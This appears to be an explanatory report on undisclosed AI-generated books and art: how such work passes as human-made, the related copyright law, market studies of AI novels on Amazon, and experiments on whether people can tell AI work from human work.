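# AI-generated books, games and art sold as human-made, and how buyers and publishers try to tell

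## What counts as AI-generated work, and how does it pass as human-made?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request, usually a typed instruction called a prompt. People use it to draft novels and make book covers and video game art, and some sell the results under a human name. *Undisclosed AI work* is work that contains AI-generated material and is sold without telling the buyer. Readers, players, publishers and stores disagree about how to spot it, and about whether particular writers and artists who deny using AI are telling the truth.

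Much of the argument depends on the distinction between *AI-generated* and *AI-assisted* work. AI-generated work consists of words, images or sounds that software produced, even if a person edited them afterwards. AI-assisted work is work that a person made while using AI for tasks such as brainstorming, checking or correction.

Wall's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* mentions Coral Hart, a romance author who talks openly about having written 200 self-published books with AI under 21 pen names. The text of those books is AI-generated. A novelist who writes every sentence and then asks a chatbot to check for continuity errors has written an AI-assisted book. A dragon on a cover is AI-generated if it came from an image generator, even if a designer repaints the claws. If the designer painted the dragon and used AI only to sharpen the picture, the cover is AI-assisted. A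 game can easily combine the two. Its shopkeepers' portraits might come straight from an image generator, while a human writer wrote all the dialogue and used AI to catch typing errors.

### Where the line blurs

Heavy editing makes it hard to decide what counts as AI-generated. If a novelist has a chatbot draft a chapter, then spends a week rewriting it until perhaps one sentence in five survives, Amazon's self-publishing service still counts the chapter as AI-generated. The Authors Guild, a professional association of American writers, was less strict in its *AI Best Practices for Authors*. It advised writers to rewrite any AI text in their own voice, and asked them to notify readers when they include an appreciable amount with little revision. By that test, the reworked chapter might not need a notice.

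A writer might instead take a detailed plot from a chatbot and write every sentence alone. According to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, the Office counts using AI for a preliminary outline as assistance, as long as the AI's output does not go directly into the book. The Guild is stricter. It wants readers to know when a writer has followed a detailed AI outline of plot, setting and characters, and it warns that a plot taken entirely from AI may break the author's contract with a publisher.

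A numerical limit doesn't settle what counts as AI-generated. The sample wording in the Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* caps AI-generated text at a trivial amount or 5%, but gives no method for counting a sentence that a chatbot drafted and the author rewrote. The Copyright Office distinguishes AI that assists a creator from AI that replaces one, but did not say where the line between them falls, as Privacy World's *Copyright Office Copyrighting AI Generated Works Requires Sufficient Human Control* (2025) points out. A rule based on origin, like Amazon's, is clear, but nobody can check a sentence's origin by looking at the finished page.

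### How AI material reaches a buyer under a human name

AI-generated work can pass as human-made partly because the finished file lacks *provenance*, the record of who made a work, with what tools and in what steps. Nothing in a manuscript's text reliably separates a sentence that a chatbot wrote from one that a person typed, and pasting the text into a new document doesn't carry over the old document's editing history. Image files can hold notes about the software that made them, but a screenshot loses those notes, and a seller can delete them.

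A book carries its author's name but no record of how it was written. Publishers, stores and readers take that name on trust, and stores do not ask authors to prove that they wrote their books. Pen names are a long-accepted custom, so an untraceable name does not prove that a book was AI-generated.

Buyers see little of a work before paying, usually a book's cover, blurb and opening pages, or a game's trailer and a few screenshots. A seller can polish all of these by hand. Repetitive phrasing that would annoy a reader over three hundred pages may also go unnoticed in a ten-page sample.

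A notice about AI use could make up for the missing record. *Disclosure* is a creator's statement to a publisher, store or buyer that they used AI. A *label* is a notice of AI use that the buyer can see. A creator can disclose AI use without a label appearing. Amazon requires self-publishing authors to declare AI-generated content, but it was not showing their answers to customers when the Guild last revised its guide.

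Without a label, the buyer has to judge from the work itself or run it through an AI detector, software that estimates whether a text or image came from AI. Either method can produce a *false positive*, which mistakes human work for AI, or a *false negative*, which misses AI work. An honest writer can lose a contract and a reputation over a false positive, while a false negative costs a reader the price of a book, and usually nobody finds out about it.

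The person named on the cover may not know either, because editors, translators, narrators and cover artists may also work on a commercial book. The Guild's model clauses bar the publisher from substantially editing a manuscript with AI, because this can put AI-generated text into the author's work. They also require the author's written consent before a publisher uses an AI translator, an AI narrator or AI-generated cover art. A human translator may still use AI, provided that the translator controls and approves each word. Freelancers hired by the author may also use AI without the author knowing. Mia Ballard, whose horror novel *Shy Girl* lost its US release in 2026 over suspicions of AI use, denies having used it and says that someone she hired to edit the book did. A client may also give a ghostwriter AI-written notes without saying where they came from, a risk that Mediabistro raises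 in its coverage of new guidelines for ghostwriters.

How many people might notice AI-generated text in a book depends largely on how it is published. A self-publishing author can upload the text and cover to a store without an editor reading it first. A book from a publishing house goes through an agent and several editors. The author also signs a contract with a warranty, a legally binding promise that the text is original. According to the Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, "original" here means created by a human author, and a publisher may be able to end the whole agreement if the author hid more than a minimal amount of AI text.

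But a warranty only lets a publisher penalize an author for lying, and doesn't help it detect the lie. Editors read for quality, and they have no better record of how a manuscript was written than the book's buyers do. Publishers also increasingly buy novels that have already done well as self-published books, as Hachette's imprint Orbit did with *Shy Girl*. Nobody at the publisher saw the first drafts of these novels being written.

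### Why buyers and publishers care

Some of the objection is about quality. Literary agents have told the Guild that they are receiving more submissions that are clearly AI-generated and noticeably lack originality and voice. This is good evidence about bad AI writing but much weaker evidence about AI writing in general, since agents cannot report the submissions they failed to recognise.

Readers may feel deceived by an AI-generated book even if they enjoyed it. In Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025), the Authors Guild argues that AI-generated books increasingly look like human ones, and that readers have a right to know which is which. Its later guidance on *Shy Girl* adds that readers feel cheated when they find out afterwards. The Guild represents writers, who have a stake in this being true, but its argument about honesty holds even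 if AI-generated books are good, as long as buyers care who wrote them.

Writers also fear for their livelihoods and complain of unfair competition from AI-generated books, which the Guild says already dominate the bestseller lists in certain categories at Amazon and other retailers. The Guild has the same worry about narrators, translators and illustrators, though it concedes that some books would never earn enough to pay for a human-read audiobook, and that AI will bring books into languages they might otherwise not reach.

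Others object to how companies built the software. Generative models learn from enormous collections of text and pictures, much of which companies gathered without asking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is paying authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a title, to settle a copyright case over pirated books. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, found authors who consider this small compensation for a continuing threat. Some novelists state their objections on the copyright page. *Don’t train your model on my novel*, a study of such pages, found that a sizeable minority of recent books forbid the use of their text for training, and that these notices typically also declare that no generative AI went into the writing. The notices probably have no legal force, but they show that some authors see refusing to supply the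 software and refusing to use it as one position. A reader who shares that position will object to an AI-generated book even if it is excellent and openly labelled.

Wall, who studies reading culture at the University of Liverpool, argues that a climate of distrust makes authors more secretive about using AI. Authors who expect disgust if they admit to it have reason to keep quiet, which leaves buyers knowing less than before.

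### Copyright and the unverifiable manuscript

Publishers have their own financial reason to care. They buy exclusive rights to copy and sell an author's text, and in the United States those rights exist only where a human was the author.

In the leading case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture, naming his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court turned down Thaler's appeal without comment on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Because Thaler claimed no human contribution, the appeals court expressly left open how much human direction would be enough for copyright.

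U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that using AI to assist human creativity does not affect copyright protection, that purely AI-generated material gets none, and that officials must judge everything in between case by case. It also concludes that prompts alone are not enough for protection with current technology. As an example, the Office asked an image generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* recounts that the software determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added an incongruous human hand. Copyright protects only the expression of an idea, and here the person supplied the idea while the software determined its expression. The Office compares trying new prompts until something good turns up to "re-rolling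 the dice", and concludes that this does not earn protection either.

When a work combines human and AI-generated material, the Office protects only the human contribution. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, it registered the human-written text and the human arrangement of the pictures, but not the AI-generated pictures. For *Rose Enigma*, an image that the artist Kris Kashtanova made by feeding a hand drawing into an image generator, it protected the parts of the drawing that still showed through. By April 2026 the Office had issued more than 6,000 registrations for works that combine the two, according to *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026).

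Two lawsuits are testing whether the Office is too strict. Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with an image he made in Midjourney, an image generator. He says he spent more than 100 hours on it, and he used over 600 prompts before finishing it in Photoshop. He argues that photographers get copyright even when chance shapes the result. The government replies that he could have registered his Photoshop work if he had disclaimed the rest, which he refused to do. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as still undecided in July. Ankit Sahni brought the second suit in May 2026, over an image he made by having AI software redo his own sunset photograph in the style of Van Gogh. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) suggests that Sahni may have the stronger facts, because he started with a picture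 that was clearly his. A win for either man might only require the Office to examine each application more closely.

A publisher faces copyright problems when nobody can establish which parts of a manuscript are AI-generated. If a chatbot wrote a third of a novel and the author hasn't said so, copyright covers the human two-thirds, but anyone may reprint the AI passages, and the publisher could grant film or translation rights that it does not fully hold. An American publisher must normally register a book before suing anyone for copying it, and the application has to disclaim the AI-generated parts, which is impossible if the publisher doesn't know where they are. The Authors Guild warned in May 2026 that knowingly failing to disclaim them can be fraud on the Copyright Office.

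The danger is probably smaller day to day, since a pirate cannot tell which passages are free to copy any better than the publisher can. It would become serious in a lawsuit, where the other side could demand the author's drafts and chat logs. AI text declared by the author is much less of a problem for the publisher, which can disclaim it and adjust the price. Wall thinks such doubts may be a big part of why Hachette dropped *Shy Girl*, though that is an outsider's inference.

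In Britain, by contrast, a work that a computer generated with no human author can still have copyright under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. The copyright belongs to whoever made the necessary arrangements, which with generative AI will usually be the person who typed the prompt, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. So a wholly AI-written novel that nobody could own in the United States may have an owner in Britain, though one without moral rights, such as the right to be named as the author. In March 2026 the UK government said that it intends to abolish the protection for wholly computer-generated works and keep it for AI-assisted ones. Artquest's *Copyright and AI Progress* notes that the government has put off the change while it monitors how people use the existing right.

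## How much undisclosed AI work is on sale, and who buys it?

Nobody can count undisclosed AI books directly, because their sellers have no reason to identify them. Researchers count new releases, run an AI detector over a sample, and compare the results with sales or reader ratings. Almost all of this research is about books on Amazon. The public figures for games come from developers' own disclosures on the Steam store, so they leave out developers who don't disclose their use of AI.

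### The flood of new titles

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), uses a sample of more than 333,000 e-books to represent the roughly 10 million that appeared on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a digest of the paper, puts new releases at about 100,000 a month in 2020–22 and over 300,000 a month by late 2025. Some categories, such as travel, grew more than fivefold. According to FlowingData (2026), Amazon said its internal figures didn't show that much growth, but it wouldn't share them.

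Bowker issues ISBNs, the numbers that identify editions of books, in the United States. Publishers Weekly's *Book output topped 4 million in 2025* (2026) gives Bowker's own totals for self-published titles: 2.46 million in 2022, 2.64 million in 2023, 2.55 million in 2024 and 3.53 million in 2025. Traditional publishers' output grew by only 10% over the same period, to 642,242. These totals count some books more than once and miss others. The hardcover, paperback and e-book of one novel each need their own ISBN, so a single book can count three times, while many e-books have no ISBN, according to Jane Friedman's *Book output tops 4 million in 2025 in the US*.

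The two counts also differ in timing. Amazon's releases began climbing faster soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but Bowker's total fell in 2024 and jumped only in 2025. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel found no surge in ISBNs or US copyright registrations up to 2024 and concluded that the influx was largely confined to Amazon. The 2025 jump makes that less certain. Bowker's Andrew Kovacs attributes the jump to new tools that help authors write, publish and market their books, and to the ease of issuing one title in several formats. Some of those tools presumably use AI, but an ISBN count can't isolate their effect.

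### How many books contain AI text

For the May 2026 revision of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel ran an AI detector on more than 50,000 randomly selected titles. It detected almost no AI use through 2022, then flagged 30% of new books in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025, according to Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026). The near-zero figure for the years before ChatGPT suggests that the detector doesn't often mistake human writing for AI, since it would otherwise have flagged more of those books.

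According to the NBER digest, 6.7 million e-books were released on Amazon from 2023 to 2025. If the detection rates hold for all of them, roughly three million contain AI text, but nobody has counted how many of those tell the buyer so. Reimers and Waldfogel expected romance to be the most affected genre because it sells so well, but FlowingData reports that they found it was nonfiction.

The study tested 1,000-word previews, so a book with an AI-written opening and the rest written by a person would look the same as one written entirely by AI. A book with AI text only in its later chapters wouldn't be counted as containing any.

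Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, checked whole books instead. They randomly picked 15,000 self-published genre novels (romance, crime, fantasy and so on) that came out on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding titles with almost no sales. Of these, 14,419 had usable sales data. They got the full texts by emailing authors, borrowing from libraries and buying the rest. They then used a detector called Pangram to label each chapter passage by passage, and sorted the novels by the share of passages not labelled human-written. None of the novels disclosed whether they contained AI text.

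| Share of text flagged | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("no AI text") | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% ("light") | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% ("substantial") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

About 37% of these novels had at least some AI text, well below the rate that Reimers and Waldfogel found for 2025. The two results may be compatible, because Chakrabarty and colleagues averaged over more than three years, left out nonfiction, and excluded unsold books, which probably contain a good deal of AI text. The detectors may also explain some of the difference. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of book reviews, warns that a detector's accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text.

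Every label other than "human written" counted as a flag, so a flagged passage might be one that a person wrote and then polished with AI. A single mistaken flag is also enough to move a human novel out of the "no AI text" group. That probably didn't happen often, because novels in this group accounted for nearly all of the sampled sales in early 2023, when few authors were using AI. The 25% cutoff is arbitrary, but moving it doesn't change the pattern. If it is raised to 50%, the novels that qualify make up 15% of the total and 7.9% of the sales.

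### How well they sell

The sales in the table cover each novel's pre-orders and roughly its first 90 days on sale. Novels with substantial AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of titles, and the gap was wider among better-selling books. They made up only 10% of the best-selling 5% of novels, while novels with no AI text made up 73%.

Novels with substantial AI text accounted for almost none of the sampled novels' sales in early 2023 and about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. Their share of all the fiction Amazon's customers read is surely smaller, because the sample has no books from before 2023 and almost none from traditional publishers.

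Chakrabarty and colleagues also ranked the sampled novels within each genre every week and looked at the top 25. By mid-2026, novels with light or substantial AI text held about 40% of those places, up from almost none, and 31% of the newcomers had substantial AI text. For a while, novels with no AI text lost their places more quickly: in the worst quarter, only about 28% stayed in the top 25 from the quarter before, though this later recovered to about 62%. These rankings cover only the sampled novels, unlike Amazon's own bestseller lists, so a novel that came 20th could rank much lower in the store.

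The most successful novel with substantial AI text brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, and each of the top 15 brought in at least $220,000, before Amazon's commission.

The successful AI novels also share more wording with older books. The researchers looked for phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. One example is "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water". Such phrases made up 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7% in the top 50 with no AI text. In 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary awards, the figure was 19.1%. The measure shows overlap with existing books in general but can't establish that software copied any particular one.

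Reimers and Waldfogel likewise found that AI books do worse. They mainly used the number of readers who rated a book as a stand-in for its sales. Books with detected AI text had fewer ratings and lower star ratings, and most had very few readers, though the gap in readership narrowed substantially between 2023 and 2025. They attribute most of the difference in quality to which authors use AI. Writers whose earlier books sold poorly are much more likely to use it, so AI may harm a book less than the raw comparison suggests.

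### Dilution

AI novels could hurt human writers even if they aren't good. When new books arrive faster than readers' spending grows, the average book earns less, which Chakrabarty and colleagues call *dilution*. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, quarterly revenue from the sampled novels rose 8.9-fold, but the number of novels selling at least one copy rose 19.2-fold, so revenue per selling novel fell by more than half.

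Those multiples overstate the change. The sample starts from zero in January 2023, so the number of novels available would have grown 13-fold by March 2026 even if authors had released them at a constant rate. It actually grew 38.3-fold. Old novels also keep selling occasional copies long after they have earned most of their income, which would lower revenue per selling novel in any case.

Comparing novels over the same launch period is a fairer test. Among novels that sold at least one copy, launch revenue per novel rose in 2024 but was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases. It fell in six of the eight genre groups, and in seven of the eight for novels with no AI text. The result for novels with no AI text is the strongest evidence in the study, because cheap AI novels can't lower an average that excludes them.

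Showing that AI caused the fall is harder, because the study is observational and prices, advertising or readers' habits may also have changed. The main argument against a general slump is that in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text arrived last and is least common, novels with no AI text earned 35% more per book in 2025 than in 2023. But this is only one group out of eight, and fantasy might have sold better in those years for reasons unrelated to AI.

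The researchers also found that novels with no AI text held about 88% of top-25 places where AI text was rarest among new releases, and about 63% where it was most common. Some of that gap is to be expected, because a larger number of AI novels will take more of the places even if each one is no likelier to succeed than before.

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were already active before language models. This and the dilution result can both be true, because an established author can keep publishing and finding readers while earning less from each book. Reimers and Waldfogel measure releases and ratings, so they could miss a fall in income.

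Readers may have benefited from AI books, which Reimers and Waldfogel estimate raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by 7% in 2025. When more books are published, readers have more chances of finding a decent one, even if the average is worse. But the estimate is sensitive to the model used to calculate it, and the January version of the paper suggested a long-run gain of a quarter to a half. It is also based on what people read, so a reader who would have refused a book on learning that AI wrote it still counts as having benefited.

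### What is known about the buyers

These sales data don't identify the buyers or show whether they knew about the AI. Subscribers to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's service for borrowing unlimited books from a catalogue for a monthly fee, may be an important part of the market. Novels with no AI text had a larger share of sales than those with substantial AI text, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with many Kindle Unlimited titles than in genres with few. This might be because subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, but the data don't separate borrowing from buying.

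Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that not disclosing AI use may help a book sell, but concede that they have no data to test this. Elizabeth Ann West thinks it does. She co-founded Future Fiction Press, which publishes only AI-generated novels and says so on their Amazon pages. "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine," she told The New York Times, according to The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots that finish a book*. Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable* notes that West also sells courses on writing with AI, so she has an interest in saying that such books sell. She has less reason to exaggerate when she says that books with an AI notice sell less well, since her own press discloses its use of AI.

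### Prolific authors and Coral Hart

Chakrabarty and colleagues could follow 824 author names after their first novel with substantial AI text. Only 385 released another such novel in the sample, and 287 of them published more books per month than before. The most productive quarter of the 385 published 60.5% of the group's later AI novels, and a few names put out dozens of books a year. But the highest-earning name made $1.7 million, before Amazon's commission, from only eight titles. One person may be behind several names, so the true concentration is probably higher.

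Coral Hart, the romance author with 21 pen names, is the best-known of these producers, but the figures for her business come from her. According to Futurism, The New York Times reported in February 2026 that she had produced more than 200 novels in the previous year. She said she had sold about 50,000 copies and earned six figures, according to Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself*. Aftermath notes that this is only about 250 copies per book, and complains that the Times did little to confirm her claims.

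By October the numbers were much larger. The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), an AFP interview, credits her with 371 titles, over US$1 million earned so far in 2026 and, by her own estimate, more than a million books sold. If the million copies are all AI books, she sold some 950,000 in about eight months, after selling 50,000 in the previous year. But the total may include the several dozen books she wrote without AI during her 14 earlier years in publishing. Her reported number of students fell from more than 1,600 in February to "several hundred" in October. Hart charges for training and is about to launch software for AI authors, so she benefits if the method looks lucrative.

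Hart supplies the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and her system drafts the whole book in one go. AI then revises the draft to fix dropped plot threads and characters whose eyes change colour. Finally, a human proofreader does some rewriting and removes any remaining signs of AI before buyers see the book. Hart mentions AI only when a sales platform requires it, and she would not tell The New York Times her current pen names. She tells critics that readers return rubbish books and hers are selling, but the interview includes no return figures.

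### Books sold under a real author's name

Some sellers use a real author's name instead of inventing one. The French author Julien Blanc-Gras found an AI-generated book being sold under his name without his consent on Amazon and other platforms. The OECD's *AI-Generated Book Falsely Attributed to French Author Sold Online* classes this as identity theft and copyright infringement, though the entry is an AI-generated summary of news reports.

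*Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, from the University of Cambridge, describes a study in which Clementine Collett surveyed 332 people in the literary world and held interviews and focus groups. Some novelists told her that books they hadn't written were on Amazon under their names. The university doesn't say how many, and people rather than AI could have written some of them. Readers who buy such a book probably choose it because they know the author, and they may blame the author if it is bad.

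## How well can people tell AI work from human work?

Most experiments on this question mix human and AI works, usually in roughly equal numbers, and ask volunteers which are which. Random guessing would get about 50% right, and most groups of volunteers do little better. A few individuals do far better, which a group's average score doesn't show.

### Pictures

In the autumn of 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures and asked them to mark each one as human or AI. Human artists made 24 of them, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to recent digital illustrations, and image generators made the other 26. More than 11,000 people took the test. According to the blog's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, the median score was 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

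Many respondents seem to have judged by style, although the organiser had warned them not to. If the mix of human and AI pictures had been even, they would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century pictures human but only 31% of the digital ones. They took all the AI-made Impressionist pictures for human work and the only human-made one, a Gauguin, for AI work.

The organiser deliberately made the test hard. He excluded AI images with garbled text or misshapen hands, and mostly avoided the glossy house style of the image generator DALL-E. He also excluded human works with obvious giveaways, such as readable text. The test therefore measured whether people notice subtle differences in style and quality, and most people don't notice many.

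Lantz's *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence* reports the critic Max Read's objection that the quiz measures how people react to image files stripped of all context. The objection is fair if the question is how people experience a painting in a gallery, but it matters less for book covers and game screenshots, which buyers mostly see as image files.

Other picture experiments have given similar or worse results. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (Grassini and Koivisto, 2024), 201 people viewed 40 images, half of them made by AI. They could not reliably tell the two kinds apart, and they liked the AI images more. Accuracy can also depend heavily on the image generator. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 studies, describes an experiment in which 104 adults looked at photorealistic images of landscapes, buildings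 and interiors. They recognised 64% of the AI images overall, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev.

### Why favourites look human

After showing respondents the 50 pictures, Astral Codex Ten asked them to name their favourite. The two most popular choices were both by AI. In *Beauty Is Human* (October 2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed the published responses, focusing on the 9,152 of the 11,123 people who had both named a favourite and judged who made it.

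These respondents judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 77% of the time. Respondents who preferred a different picture said the same of those pictures only 55% of the time. Chen and colleagues adjusted for how often each person answered "human" and how human-made each picture looked to people in general. After that adjustment, people were still 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if they had picked it as a favourite. The link appeared for all 50 pictures and was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones.

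Respondents were better at identifying a human-made picture when it was their favourite, but about 21 points less accurate on an AI favourite than on other AI pictures. Preferring a picture was also no sign that a human had made it, since 56% of the favourites were by AI. When choosing the picture they were surest a human had made, 30% of respondents picked an AI one.

The pattern held among people who dislike AI art. Of the 1,106 respondents who gave it the lowest score on a five-point scale, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, slightly below AI's 52% share of the pictures. Of those who did, 80% believed that a person had made it. This means 37% of all the respondents who most disliked AI art chose an AI picture that they took for human work, compared with 34% of those who liked AI art most. The latter group chose AI pictures more often but was also more likely to recognise them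 as AI.

The critics did slightly better on the test than the admirers, at 64% against 60%. Their mistakes were concentrated among the AI pictures they liked, partly because those pictures looked human to other people too. But even when critics and admirers had chosen the same AI picture as a favourite, the critics were about nine points more likely to think a person had made it. Astral Codex Ten notes that the critics may be tired of seeing so many bad AI pictures in the same house style, which the test had mostly excluded, so choosing an AI favourite doesn't make them hypocrites.

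The link between liking a picture and thinking it human may have several causes. One possibility is that people enjoy a picture less when they suspect AI made it, just as they tend to rate a work lower when a label says AI made it. The link was strongest among the harshest critics, at 24.8 points, and weakest among the keenest admirers, at 16.6, which fits this explanation. Respondents also chose their favourite after judging all 50 pictures, so they could have picked from those they had already marked as human.

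Enjoying a work might also make people more likely to believe a human made it. Someone moved by a picture may reason that only a person with something to express could have made it. This would help explain why the link persists among people who like AI art and have less reason to mark it down. Chen and colleagues found the same link in an experiment where readers rated each poem before saying who wrote it. This suggests that the liking came first, but not conclusively, because a reader can start to suspect AI halfway through a poem and rate it lower.

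Alternatively, something else may produce both reactions. Recognising a famous painting may lead some people to like it and also know that a human painted it, but this can't be the main reason, because the link was just as strong among the 4,704 respondents who had seen none of the pictures before. Recognition also wouldn't explain the AI favourites. A feeling that the artist meant something by a detail is harder to rule out, since an AI picture can produce that feeling too. People may also want their answers to be consistent.

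The data can't separate these explanations, because nobody controlled what the respondents liked or believed. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that could, based on an older finding that a good mood stops affecting people's judgments once someone points out its source. If people treat their pleasure as evidence of a human artist, pointing out that some of it has an unrelated source should weaken the link between pleasure and belief. If believing the artist is human causes the pleasure, pointing this out should make little difference.

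Whichever explanation is right, the link is a problem for buyers, because people mostly buy covers, prints and games they like the look of, and those are the works they are most likely to mistake for human work if AI made them. This is an inference, since nobody in the test was spending money.

### Poems

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published an experiment in which people did slightly worse than chance. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 participants each read ten poems, five by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in the same poet's style. They had to say which were which, and got 46.6% right, a figure given in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*

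People who can see no difference between AI and human poems should score about 50%. The participants scored lower, and since they judged ten poems each, for a total of more than 16,000 judgments, the shortfall probably isn't bad luck. To score reliably below 50%, people must be noticing a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

A second experiment gave much the same result. Its 230 readers, who weren't told who had written the poems, got 47.3% right. They called 61% of the AI poems human, but only 55% of the human ones. They also rated the AI poems higher for quality, with an average of 5.30 out of 7 against 4.18 for the human poems.

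Porter and Machery suggest that readers preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. The human poems included work by Chaucer and T.S. Eliot, and about 90% of participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most. When participants explained their guesses, they complained more often that the human poems didn't make sense than that the AI poems didn't. More experienced readers did not do measurably better.

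The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks the headline finding is misleading. In *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he went through all 100 poems and found that ChatGPT had used very few forms. Nearly all of its poems rhyme AABB or ABAB, and most are in four-line stanzas. A simple rule based on rhyme and stanza form correctly sorts about 88% of the poems as human or AI. Davis wrote the rule after seeing the poems, which may inflate that figure, but it also got 85% right on an anthology of 702 human poems.

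So there was plenty to notice, but participants didn't know what to look for. Davis expects that they would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind. That seems likely for ChatGPT-3.5, although he didn't run the experiment. The researchers also used the first five poems that ChatGPT produced for each poet, regardless of quality. One was just the opening of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*. Someone trying to sell AI poems would presumably pick the best ones.

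### Fiction

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked readers which of two passages was better, without asking which was by AI. The human passages came from 28 writers at leading American creative-writing programmes. Each wrote extracts of up to 450 words, and between them they imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

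The researchers produced the AI passages in two ways. For the *prompted* version, they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the human writers: 20 sample passages by the author being imitated, a description of that author's style and a detailed account of what the extract should contain. For the *fine-tuned* version, they further trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

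The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online then compared a human extract with an AI one without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In half of the comparisons, participants chose the extract they thought was better written. In the other half, they also saw a passage by the real author and chose the extract they thought was closer to its style. If they had no preference, they would choose the AI extract 50% of the time.

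| How often the AI extract won | Writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | about 27% | about 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
| Style, prompted AI | about 29% | about 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues give the percentages for fine-tuned AI directly, and those for prompted AI follow from the odds ratios they report.

The writers clearly preferred human work to prompted AI work, so they must have noticed some difference. After the AI was fine-tuned, they preferred its work instead. General readers slightly preferred the prompted AI work for quality and had no real preference on style. The New York Times got a similar result from a blind quiz in 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

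A reader might recognise an extract as AI and still prefer it, so preferences don't show whether readers can tell the difference. The study's evidence on recognition comes from an AI detector, Pangram, which flagged 97% of the prompted extracts as AI, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Each fine-tuned model wrote one extract for the experiment, so 3% means one out of 30. The sample is small, but the fall from 97% to 3% is far too large to be chance.

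Fine-tuning seems to have removed some of the habits that made AI writing recognizable, such as heavy use of clichés. Readers probably don't find extracts from fine-tuned models easy to identify, and The New Yorker has reported that even accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing.

The contest was not quite even, because the fine-tuned models had trained on all the author's published work, while the human writers' instructions included 20 passages. The writers were also imitating someone else, so the results don't show that readers prefer AI to an author writing in their own voice. General readers hardly agreed about which extracts were better, so their average preference is a poor guide to what any one reader would prefer.

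But a dishonest seller could easily do the same. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81, not including the considerable work of turning that text into a coherent novel.

### Who does better?

People who often use chatbots for writing and editing get the best results at identifying AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, using 300 non-fiction articles of roughly 1,000 words or less. Half came from publications such as The New York Times and National Geographic, and AI wrote the other half to the same headlines.

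An initial test used 60 articles. Four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing recognised 57% of the AI articles, but also mistook about half of the human ones for AI. This was only slightly better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five frequent users recognised 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged only about 3% of the human ones.

The five frequent users then judged the other 240 articles. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the full 300, though they had no training and no feedback on their mistakes. Rewording the AI articles sentence by sentence didn't fool them. The researchers then paid them for a list of the clues they looked for and told OpenAI's o1-pro model to write articles that avoided those clues, but the majority vote was still right every time.

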